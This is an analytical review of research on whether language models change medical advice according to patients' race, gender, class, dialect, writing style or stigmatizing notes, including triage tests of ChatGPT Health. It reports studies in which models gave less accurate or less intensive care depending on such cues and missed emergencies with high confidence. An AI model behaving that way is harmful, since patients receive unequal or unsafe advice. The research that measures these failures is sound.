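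The effect of a demographic label also depends on what the model is asked. If the question is about mental health, a case of abdominal pain may contain almost nothing relevant except a label such as "transgender", so the label can determine the answer. Labels have less room to affect answers about pain. In the Q-Pain tests, differences between the clinical cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. Young and Matthews required short answers in a fixed format, and acknowledge that longer, freer answers might reveal a bias that their test missed.

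The choice of baseline can inflate an effect. Omar and colleagues, like Aljohani and colleagues, compared labelled patients with an unlabelled one, so some of the differences they found may come from adding any label at all. That cannot explain Omar and colleagues' income result, because the high-income label increased testing and the low-income label reduced it.

Statistical correction also contributes to the disagreement. In the 2024 version of Omar's study, the higher urgency for Black patients had a P value of 0.02. With 23 labels and four questions, the researchers made 92 comparisons, and chance alone would produce four or five results below 0.05. Strict correction prevents such false alarms but can hide small real effects. EQUITRIAGE had enough pairs to detect DeepSeek-V3.1's 4.4-point shift against women, but the pain study, with 50 cases, could easily have missed an effect of that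 size in its opioid decisions.

Newer models may be less biased on some tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Logé and colleagues, who created Q-Pain, found differences between race and gender groups in GPT-2's and GPT-3's answers. Cameron Young and colleagues (unconnected with Young and Matthews) later gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. This finding and the 2026 results suggest progress on pain. But GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o on Omar's four questions, and o3-mini wrote more stereotyped cases than GPT-4, so progress on one task is weak evidence of progress on another.

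A result for one model may not apply to the same model in a different setup. Young and Matthews ran a compressed version of Gemma 3 on their own computer and also ran Gemma 3 through a commercial service. Its pain ratings were almost identical, but it recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through the service. Differences between models were larger: one model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, and another in 93%. In this task, the choice of model affected a patient's treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. The proprietary models in the study were smaller, cheaper ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the study's reassuring results may not hold for their developers' most capable models.

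## Experiments that convey identity indirectly

A model that answers cautiously when a prompt names the patient's race may still react to indirect cues that real patients give, such as their wording or circumstances. Young and Matthews cite Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), who found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that dialect alone could produce racist decisions.

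Names made no reliable difference in Young and Matthews' pain study, but a name adds only a word or two to a case. Richer cues are more realistic but harder to interpret, because they change the text's length, vocabulary and content as well as the patient's apparent identity.

### The same case in three voices

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 cases from US medical licensing exam questions in three voices. The clinical voice resembled a doctor's notes. In the "socioeconomic" voice, the patient talked about money and work problems. In the "cultural" voice, the patient talked about family and tradition and described symptoms in metaphors. The researchers told the model not to use demographic labels. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept every original fact, and three physicians who read the retellings of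 100 cases found none missing.

Twelve open models then answered the questions. They were right 63.5% of the time in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Accuracy was on average 9.6 percentage points lower in the two patient voices than in the clinical voice (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), and every model did worse in both. The models got 36.5% of the questions wrong in the clinical voice and an average of 46.2% wrong in the patient voices, or 26% more.

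Larger models were more accurate overall but did not have smaller gaps. But all twelve models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial models.

One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, mismanages his money and struggles to name objects. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. The main alternative, Lewy body dementia, typically causes visual hallucinations, which this man does not have. The table shows the answers of 11 of the 12 models. The researchers also tested rewriting as a remedy, and the table omits the twelfth model because it often failed to follow the rewriting instructions.

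| Voice | How the text rules out hallucinations | Chose Pick's disease | Chose Lewy body dementia | Chose Pick's disease after rewriting the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | He "denies" them | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Socioeconomic | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Cultural | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor of phantoms and spirits for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because the socioeconomic version contains no such metaphor and produced the same answers. That version also ends with the full original exam text, which rules out hallucinations.

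The clinical retelling may also give away part of the diagnosis. The exam text describes a man who is rude to customers, has trouble managing his finances and can't find words. In the clinical retelling, these become "social disinhibition", "executive dysfunction" and "progressive anomia", which are textbook terms for symptoms of frontotemporal dementia. A model that reads the patient's own account has to translate the symptoms itself. The study compared the retellings with each other and not with the original questions, so some of the gap may come from clinical retellings being easier than the original questions.

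### What else differed between the voices

The patient voices differed from the clinical one in several other ways. They often added relevant details, such as a home remedy, and about half of them did not give the patient's age as a number. Singh and colleagues checked whether the gap survived in groups of questions without these differences:

| Questions included | Number | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
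| At most one relevant detail added in each patient voice | 344 | 9.4 points |
| Age given as a number in both patient voices | 299 | 8.5 points |
| Both of the above | 106 | 6.5 points |
| Socioeconomic retelling includes the full original text | 84 | 6.8 points |

Added details and missing ages therefore explain only part of the gap. Length is harder to rule out because the patient retellings averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical versions. The gap was about the same for the shorter and longer halves of the retellings, but even the shorter half was probably much longer than the clinical versions.

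The retelling model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, also differed between voices, at 0.25 for the clinical voice and 0.90 for the other two. The researchers did not produce a neutral version at the higher temperature, so they cannot separate the effect of voice from the effect of more random wording. They claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

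The voices also don't represent real groups of patients. The shopkeeper in the cultural version complains that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". The physicians rated this voice the least realistic, and nobody from the communities it might evoke reviewed it. The 9.6 points are evidence that exam scores overstate how well these models handle a patient's own account, but they are not an estimate of how much accuracy any group loses.

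### Instructions and rewriting

Singh and colleagues tried several remedies on the 11 models that could carry out all of them. In one, the model rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette, then answered from the vignette alone. In another, it extracted the facts into a fixed form.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
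| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Rewriting as a clinical vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Extracting facts into a form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

The instruction narrowed the gap slightly, but only by making the models less accurate in the clinical voice. Rewriting halved the gap by improving accuracy in the patient voices by 3.9 points without raising it in the clinical voice. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in the patient voices by just as much, but it left a larger gap because it also raised accuracy in the clinical voice. A patient who uses one of the patient voices would therefore do about equally well with either method.

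Rewriting also introduces errors. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a specific age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off. Between a fifth and a third included a measurement or dose that was not in the original account. The rewrites kept only 81% to 84% of the clinical facts in the patient voices, compared with 96% in the clinical voice, and these losses account for most of the remaining gap.

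### Typos, capital letters and dramatic language

Smaller changes to a message can also alter the advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 cancer-patient questions written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed the questions in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces, all capitals, and uncertain or dramatic ("colorful") language, and swapping the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or use a resource such as a test.

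Dramatic language changed the advice about managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than the instability floor, a gender swap 7.8 points more often, and typos 7.0 points more often. The edits also made models more likely to wrongly recommend staying at home, by 5.9 points for dramatic language, 5.1 for a gender swap, 4.6 for all lower case and 1.8 for typos.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the models must also have made fewer mistakes of the opposite kind, such as sending people to a clinician unnecessarily. This is still worrying, because missed care is usually more dangerous than an unneeded appointment.

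In a second experiment with 1,333 diagnostic cases, accuracy did fall, by about 7 points on average. Swapping the patient's gender in the written cases lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, and so did putting the text in lower case. This suggests that the models were sensitive to changes in the text generally rather than to gender specifically. The average losses were almost identical for written cases (7.5 points) and conversations with several turns (7.6 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in conversation.

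The researchers also found that the changes harmed women more. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly told to manage at home, and extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women. But the women and men were different patients with different complaints, so their illnesses could explain some of the difference. The same caution applies to a similar gap the researchers found after removing all mention of gender and grouping patients by the gender each model guessed.

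It is also unclear whom the changes represent. The researchers used typos and extra spaces to stand for people with limited English or little experience with technology, and dramatic language for people with a dramatic disposition. A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions and classified every model's advice.

### Doubt and blame in a doctor's notes

A model that reads medical records gets the patient's story in a clinician's words, which may carry the clinician's attitude. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with stigmatizing ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. Three of their pairs show the method:

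| Neutral | Stigmatizing |
|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options for each patient. All nine chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single phrase changed decisions significantly, and more phrases had a larger effect. Phrases expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. The reduction was largest for patients with fibromyalgia, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm their symptoms.

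The researchers also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and, for three of the conditions, races, with 128 combinations for each version of a note. These details had far less effect than the stigmatizing language. Such language can produce unequal care if clinicians use it more often about some groups, even though it is not itself a demographic cue. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of health records by Beach and colleagues on racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility. A model could therefore ignore a patient's stated race and still pass on a racial bias from the notes.

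The experiment is better evidence that treatment differed than that the treatment was wrong. Huang and colleagues gave the highest score to the most comprehensive option, such as both a scan and a surgical referral for knee pain, but the most comprehensive care is not necessarily the best. Some of the phrases also change the clinical information. "Poor effort" is a different examination finding from movement limited by discomfort, and "frequently overuses" describes a more serious problem than "sometimes requires more", so a careful doctor might reasonably respond to them differently. Changing "has" to "is insisting" is a cleaner test because it adds only the writer's doubt.

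The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Increasing reasoning for the worst-affected model in each condition reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Having the model first rewrite the notes neutrally helped less. Rewriting may have worked better for Singh and colleagues because money worries and family stories are easy to remove, whereas a single verb can convey doubt in an otherwise clinical sentence.

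Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, used patients' health outcomes to tell harmful changes in priority from reasonable ones. According to Young and Matthews, who do not give effect sizes, a psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not. This pattern fits the earlier experiments, in which labels for housing had much larger effects than labels for race.

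### Smokers who describe themselves

Users also tell a chatbot about themselves to get better advice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects advice on quitting smoking. They wrote 12 personas, each a sentence or two in the first person, such as "I'm a 68-year-old retired postal worker." The personas stated their age, but the adults' occupations only implied their social class. Six models answered four questions from each persona, five times with a special system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot) and five times without, for 2,880 responses.

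Without the prompt, every model named prescription medications for quitting less often to 16-year-olds than to adults:

| Model | Age 16, no prompt | Age 40, no prompt | Age 16, with prompt | Age 40, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 65% | 87% | 87% |
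| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 98% | 75% | 75% |

US regulators have not approved these medications for adolescents, so part of this difference may be good medicine.

Five of the six models gave fewer facts to personas who claimed expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven basic facts and gave experts 2.74. One of its shortest answers, with only two facts, went to a lung specialist who smoked. The models may have left out basics that experts would be expected to know. All six models were also less likely to refer experts to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 26% of its answers to experts and 69% of those to novices.

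People in high-status jobs received fewer facts but also fewer deflections, so this is not clearly a bias for or against them. The experts and novices also had different smoking histories, so the study cannot isolate the effect of occupation or expertise.

The system prompt set what Yousefi and colleagues call a "factual floor". It told the models to give every user the same core facts whenever relevant, including medication names, but let them adapt their tone and vocabulary. It made an exception for pregnancy, the subject of one of the four questions. This exception accounts for most of the fall in Grok's rate for 40-year-olds.

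The prompt nearly eliminated the age gap in every model, while Singh and colleagues had much less success telling models to ignore a patient's style. One likely reason is that the prompt specified what the answer must include instead of what the model should ignore. The task was also far easier, because a model can name a drug when told to, but telling it to diagnose correctly doesn't make the diagnosis correct.

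The side effects varied by model. On the three questions that did not concern pregnancy, Claude Sonnet's average rose from 3.71 facts to 5.08, while Grok's fell from 6.14 to 5.53. Grok's answers became about half as long and mentioned health risks less often, even though the prompt required them. The scoring relied on a crude word search, so a response that warned against a drug counted the same as one that recommended it.

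### Different cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can use names, dialects and labels interchangeably to convey identity to a model. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and two small open models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. The health questions described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, a stated label, earlier conversations with real users, or a translation into African American English.

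The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer given without any cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation near 1 means two cues shifted the answers in nearly the same pattern across questions.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and stated labels | 0.84 |
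| Same race, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the user's race did. This may be partly because names and labels both appeared as a line of stored memory, while the dialect versions reworded the question itself.

A model can be biased even when its answers to Black and White users are highly correlated. If it suggested a salary exactly $5,000 lower to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared average outcomes as well. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no racial difference, while labels and dialect often produced one. The size and direction of the difference could depend on the cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, some cues favoured Black users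 and others favoured White users.

These results only partly support the idea that indirect cues expose a bias that labels hide. Answers to Black and White users differed less when race was conveyed by name than by label, perhaps because a first name is a weak signal of race. Dialect had a stronger effect, but it also changes the grammar of the question, and many Black Americans do not use it.

An experiment with one type of cue can therefore support a claim about that cue, but not about "race" in general. A stronger claim would need several kinds of cue to have effects in the same direction. Claims about class have the same problem. The socioeconomic voice in Singh's study combined money worries with informal grammar and a much longer text, and any of these could have caused the errors. Cues can also overlap, as when clinicians infer class from a patient's race.

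Null results have the same limit. The pain study's reassuring findings apply only to stated labels and first names, so a patient who describes the same pain in African American English might still get different advice.

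## Clinicians and models on the same cases, and products in public use

The experiments described so far gave clinicians and models different patients and asked them different questions, so they can't show whether a patient's identity sways clinicians or models more. For a fair comparison, both must answer the same cases with the same demographic cues. Few researchers have attempted this, and the first attempts fell short.

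### Two comparisons from 2023

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, gave 45 short cases to three physicians and to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. GPT-4 diagnosed 44 cases correctly, and the physicians' consensus diagnosis was correct in 41. GPT-4 and the physicians both chose the right level of urgency in 30 cases.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 the cases again with a sentence stating the patient's race. It chose the right urgency in 28 of the 45 cases when the patient was Black or Hispanic and in 30 when the patient was White or Asian. Ito and colleagues concluded that racial bias probably did not affect GPT-4's decisions, but 45 cases are too few to show that. Even when race wasn't mentioned, GPT-4's triage answer varied across three runs in nine of the cases. It recognized all 15 emergencies when the patient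 was Asian or Hispanic, 12 when the patient was White and 11 when the patient was Black. Chance could easily produce that spread, but a serious bias could too. The physicians never saw the versions that stated race, so the study compares them with GPT-4 on accuracy but not on bias.

In *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) reused 19 vignettes from earlier experiments on clinicians. They entered each demographic version into ChatGPT and Google's Bard and saved the first answer. In one heart case, about 40% of physicians who saw a Black patient thought coronary disease very likely, compared with 30% of those who saw a White patient. ChatGPT called the disease likely in White patients and Black men, but unlikely in Black women and Hispanic patients.

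The study compares single chatbot answers with percentages for physicians, which can make the chatbots' differences look starker. If a chatbot answers yes half the time whatever the patient's race, two saved answers will differ in half of tests. The study therefore can't show whether the chatbots were more biased than the clinicians or only less consistent.

In a case of severe acne, both clinicians and chatbots favored the drug isotretinoin more for a man than for a woman. About 43% of clinicians recommended it for the man and about a quarter for the woman, and both chatbots put it first only for the man. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so the difference may have a medical reason.

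### Doctors and models reading the same edited cases

The best comparison so far is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the team that tested typos and dramatic language in 2025. The researchers asked ten physicians and five models three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to come in, and whether to order a test or referral. The cases included Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. The researchers swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient's words slightly more dramatic or more hesitant. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer among the three who read the original served as the reference.

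The table averages the published results over the three questions. "Stable cases" are those in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit.

| Who answered | Accuracy on original cases | Change after gender edits, all cases | Change after gender edits, stable cases | Change after tone edits, stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2.2 points | +0.3 points | +1.3 points |
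| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.8% | −2.2 points | −2.0 points | −4.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.4 points | −1.8 points | −5.4 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.1% | −3.3 points | −3.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10.4 points | −10.4 points | −15.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.0% | −15.0 points | −14.9 points | −13.6 points |

Across all cases, gender edits reduced Llama's accuracy no more than the physicians', and reduced GPT-4o's and MedGemma's by about a point more. Only Qwen and DeepSeek did much worse. The physicians' loss is probably overstated, because their votes on the original cases helped set the reference answer and so raised their starting score. The stable cases instead understate how often physicians changed their advice, because selecting those cases excludes most of the changes. In these cases, Qwen and DeepSeek often changed their advice when most physicians saw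 no reason to.

That isn't necessarily gender bias. Qwen and DeepSeek lost about as much accuracy or more when the researchers changed only the patient's tone, so they seem to react to editing in general. The direction of any bias also needs a separate check. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men on whether a patient should come in, which the researchers describe as a disadvantage for women. But after they swapped the genders, it was still 5.5 points less accurate for the patients who had originally been women. If gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it, so most of the gap must come from the women's cases being harder for this model.

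The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. All five models are old or small by current standards, and the study did not vary race or class. Nobody has yet shown whether models react more than doctors to those cues in the same cases.

### Doctors who change their answers after consulting GPT-4

A biased model might do less harm if a doctor makes the final decision, or more if the doctor trusts it too readily. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with a filmed patient, as Schulman's team had done in 1999. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch either a White man or a Black woman describe the same symptoms after a walk. After answering each of four multiple-choice questions, the physicians consulted GPT-4 and could change their answer.

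| Patient | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. With 25 physicians for each patient, the trial supports the weaker claim that GPT-4 probably did not widen or narrow the gap between the patients by 15 percentage points. Scores could change only by whole questions, and the average gain was about 0.7 of a question. This alone means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the gains for the two patients must extend at least 6 points in each direction, and it could plausibly extend 10. The trial could easily have missed a change of a few points, which is the size of most effects in the larger vignette experiments.

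The design also gave a biased model little opportunity to bias the physicians' answers. On the first two questions, every physician saw the same GPT-4 answer, prepared in advance. Those questions therefore test whether physicians accept the same advice equally readily for different patients, not whether GPT-4's advice differs between patients. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so a second look may explain part of the improvement.

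The largest difference between the patients was present from the start, when physicians were 16 points more accurate for the Black woman. An earlier study with the same case and films had instead found bias in the usual direction. The researchers suggest that being observed on a video call may have changed the physicians' behaviour. Only one actor played each patient, so differences in their performances could also explain the result.

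### The test of ChatGPT Health

These studies all used models under research conditions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer product, ChatGPT Health, within days of its launch in January 2026. ChatGPT Health is a section of ChatGPT that answers health questions and can suggest how urgently to see a doctor.

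The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, with two options for each, as well as whether family or friends commented on the symptoms and whether there was an obstacle such as poor insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for stay at home, B for see a doctor within weeks, C for see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for go to the emergency department now.

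The result that made headlines was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concerned just two illnesses. The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies:

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
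| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers included. One of the journal's reviewers wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that if the 16 variations barely affect the answers, the 960 tests are not really separate.

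### Race, gender and reassurance from friends

Among the cases that clearly needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses (17.0%) and White patients in 16 of 112 (14.3%). The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. Neither difference was significant, but the interval for race ran from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that this range precludes firm conclusions about fairness, so their data don't support their statement that the product showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

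The racial difference of three responses comes entirely from one vignette, the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results. In that case, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the Black patient in four of eight responses and the White patient in one of eight. With so few responses, chance is a reasonable explanation, and only more runs of that case could rule it out.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompt stated race for Black patients but not for White patients, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of race from the effect of adding any label at all, which changed many answers in the triage study by Aljohani's team.

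Only comments from family and friends, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", had a significant effect. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without such a comment and 13.3% with one. The odds ratio of 11.7, from a model that compares responses within each vignette, makes this 10-percentage-point difference look very large.

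The abstract attributes this to people minimizing the symptoms, but some of the comments raised a false alarm instead, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In the clear cases, comments had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly less common with comments than without (13.4% against 17.9%). The comments made recommendations in borderline cases less stable, but the test does not show that a dismissive relative regularly stops ChatGPT Health from recommending emergency care when it is needed.

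### OpenAI's objection and the attempted replication

An OpenAI spokesperson called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's prompt included an instruction to choose a letter even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask for more information.

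Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the 60 published vignettes, without the demographic variations, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the under-triage rates were:

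| Wording of the case | Model chose a letter | Model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Free answers therefore looked worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. Much of the increase may come from the scoring. The models often told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood glucose or ketone reading was high. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and had to convert each free answer into one letter, and they usually chose C for this advice. But the models may also have given different advice when they answered freely, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

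In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the reverse. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 25 of 25 free answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. The answer format had a large effect in both experiments, but the direction depended on the case.

The original 52% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the product is. The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it tested other models. It also casts doubt on the reference answer for asthma. The three physicians who set the original answers had classed the case as an emergency based on guidelines, but in the replication a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered same-day care appropriate.

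Later tests of other models found fewer missed emergencies, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots reported high confidence each time, so a user could not have spotted the errors from how certain the chatbot seemed.

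### Members of the public using a model

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy vignettes probably overstate the product's performance, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. They cite a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In that trial, 1,298 people in Britain each read one of ten medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

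Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right place to seek care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models' accuracy was mostly lost in their conversations with users, a problem that a high score on written cases would not have revealed. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions.

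The same caution applies to demographic cues. A model may treat two patients in vignettes identically and still serve two groups of users unequally, for example if people in one group mention fewer symptoms or are less likely to follow the advice. A gap that appears in a single exchange could also disappear if the model asks a good follow-up question. Researchers would need to recruit users from different groups to measure these effects, because editing a vignette can't show how people talk to a chatbot.

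### Obstacles to testing products from outside

Even a test with written cases is hard to run on a consumer product. Young and Matthews ran their large pain study cheaply by connecting a program to the models through an application programming interface (API), the service developers use. The ChatGPT Health team had five people collect responses through the website on their own machines. The team ran each condition only once, so it could not measure the instability floor. A test would need roughly 2,900 urgent or emergency responses for each race to have an 80% chance of detecting a true racial gap in under-triage of 2.7 points, the size the team observed.

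Companies make a test of that size difficult. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacles they met when they tried to test whether consumer chatbots answer different kinds of users differently. Terms of service restrict large-scale automated testing, rate limits cap the number of questions, and bot detection blocks programs that imitate a person at a browser. Breaking the terms is generally not a crime, but a company can close the researchers' accounts, block their internet addresses or sue them.

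Testing through an API avoids most of these problems, but it may miss important behaviour because the product can add its own instructions, safety features and memory of earlier chats. In the ChatGPT Health test, a banner offering a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included his normal test results. The banner is part of the product, so a test of the underlying model could have missed this failure.

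Personalization is a particular problem for research on demographic cues. Gorijavolu and colleagues could not tell whether location, cookies, account history or subscription type affected the answers, and they could not always reset a session to a clean state. If two accounts receive different advice, the difference may come from the cue in the question, something the company has inferred about the account holder, or random variation.

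Companies also change their products without telling users. Goh and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave consistent advice on their chest pain case until August 2023. By May 2024, it sometimes responded to the same prompts by recommending a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. Without a version number, outsiders can't tell whether a study failed to replicate because it was wrong or because the product changed. Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to publish version identifiers, disclose which user signals affect health answers and give independent researchers protected access. Their paper describes the obstacles but doesn't report how often answers differed between users, so the size of any differences in ordinary use is unknown.

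## When a patient's identity should change the advice

A researcher who finds that two patients get different advice still has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. Many tests of language models skip this step. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups identically.

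### The argument that any change is bias

For medical advice, the reasoning behind that assumption has three premises:

1. The two versions of a case contain the same clinical facts.
2. The right advice depends only on the clinical facts.
3. If two cases have the same right answer, two different answers cannot both be right.

It follows that a model that changes its answer has made a mistake in at least one version.

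Each premise fails in some cases. The first fails when identity is itself a clinical fact. For example, a patient's sex matters when a 25-year-old has abdominal pain, because a woman may be pregnant. The second leaves out circumstances such as whether the patient can pay for a drug or get to a clinic. The third fails when guidelines allow either of two courses of action.

The more general objection to the first premise is that a patient's identity can change the probability of a disease.

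### How a base rate can justify different advice

Suppose that, among patients with a certain complaint, 10% of those in group A have a serious disease and 2% of those in group B. These numbers are invented. A doctor then finds a sign that is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. To update the probability, the doctor converts it to odds, multiplies by 5 and converts back:

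- In group A, the odds start at 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.556, and 0.556 ÷ 1.556 is a probability of 36%.
- In group B, the odds start at 2 to 98, or 0.020. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.102, and 0.102 ÷ 1.102 is a probability of 9%.

If the doctor orders a scan whenever the probability is above 15%, only the patient from group A gets one. The doctor has applied the same rule to both patients, so a tester would be wrong to count the difference as bias.

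The argument is valid, but it applies to a limited range of findings. With these base rates and this threshold, the two patients should get different advice only if the finding's likelihood ratio is between about 1.6 and 8.6. After a weaker finding neither needs a scan, and after a stronger one both do. The conclusion also depends on the base rates. If group B's true base rate is 4%, the probability after the finding is 17%, and both patients should have the scan.

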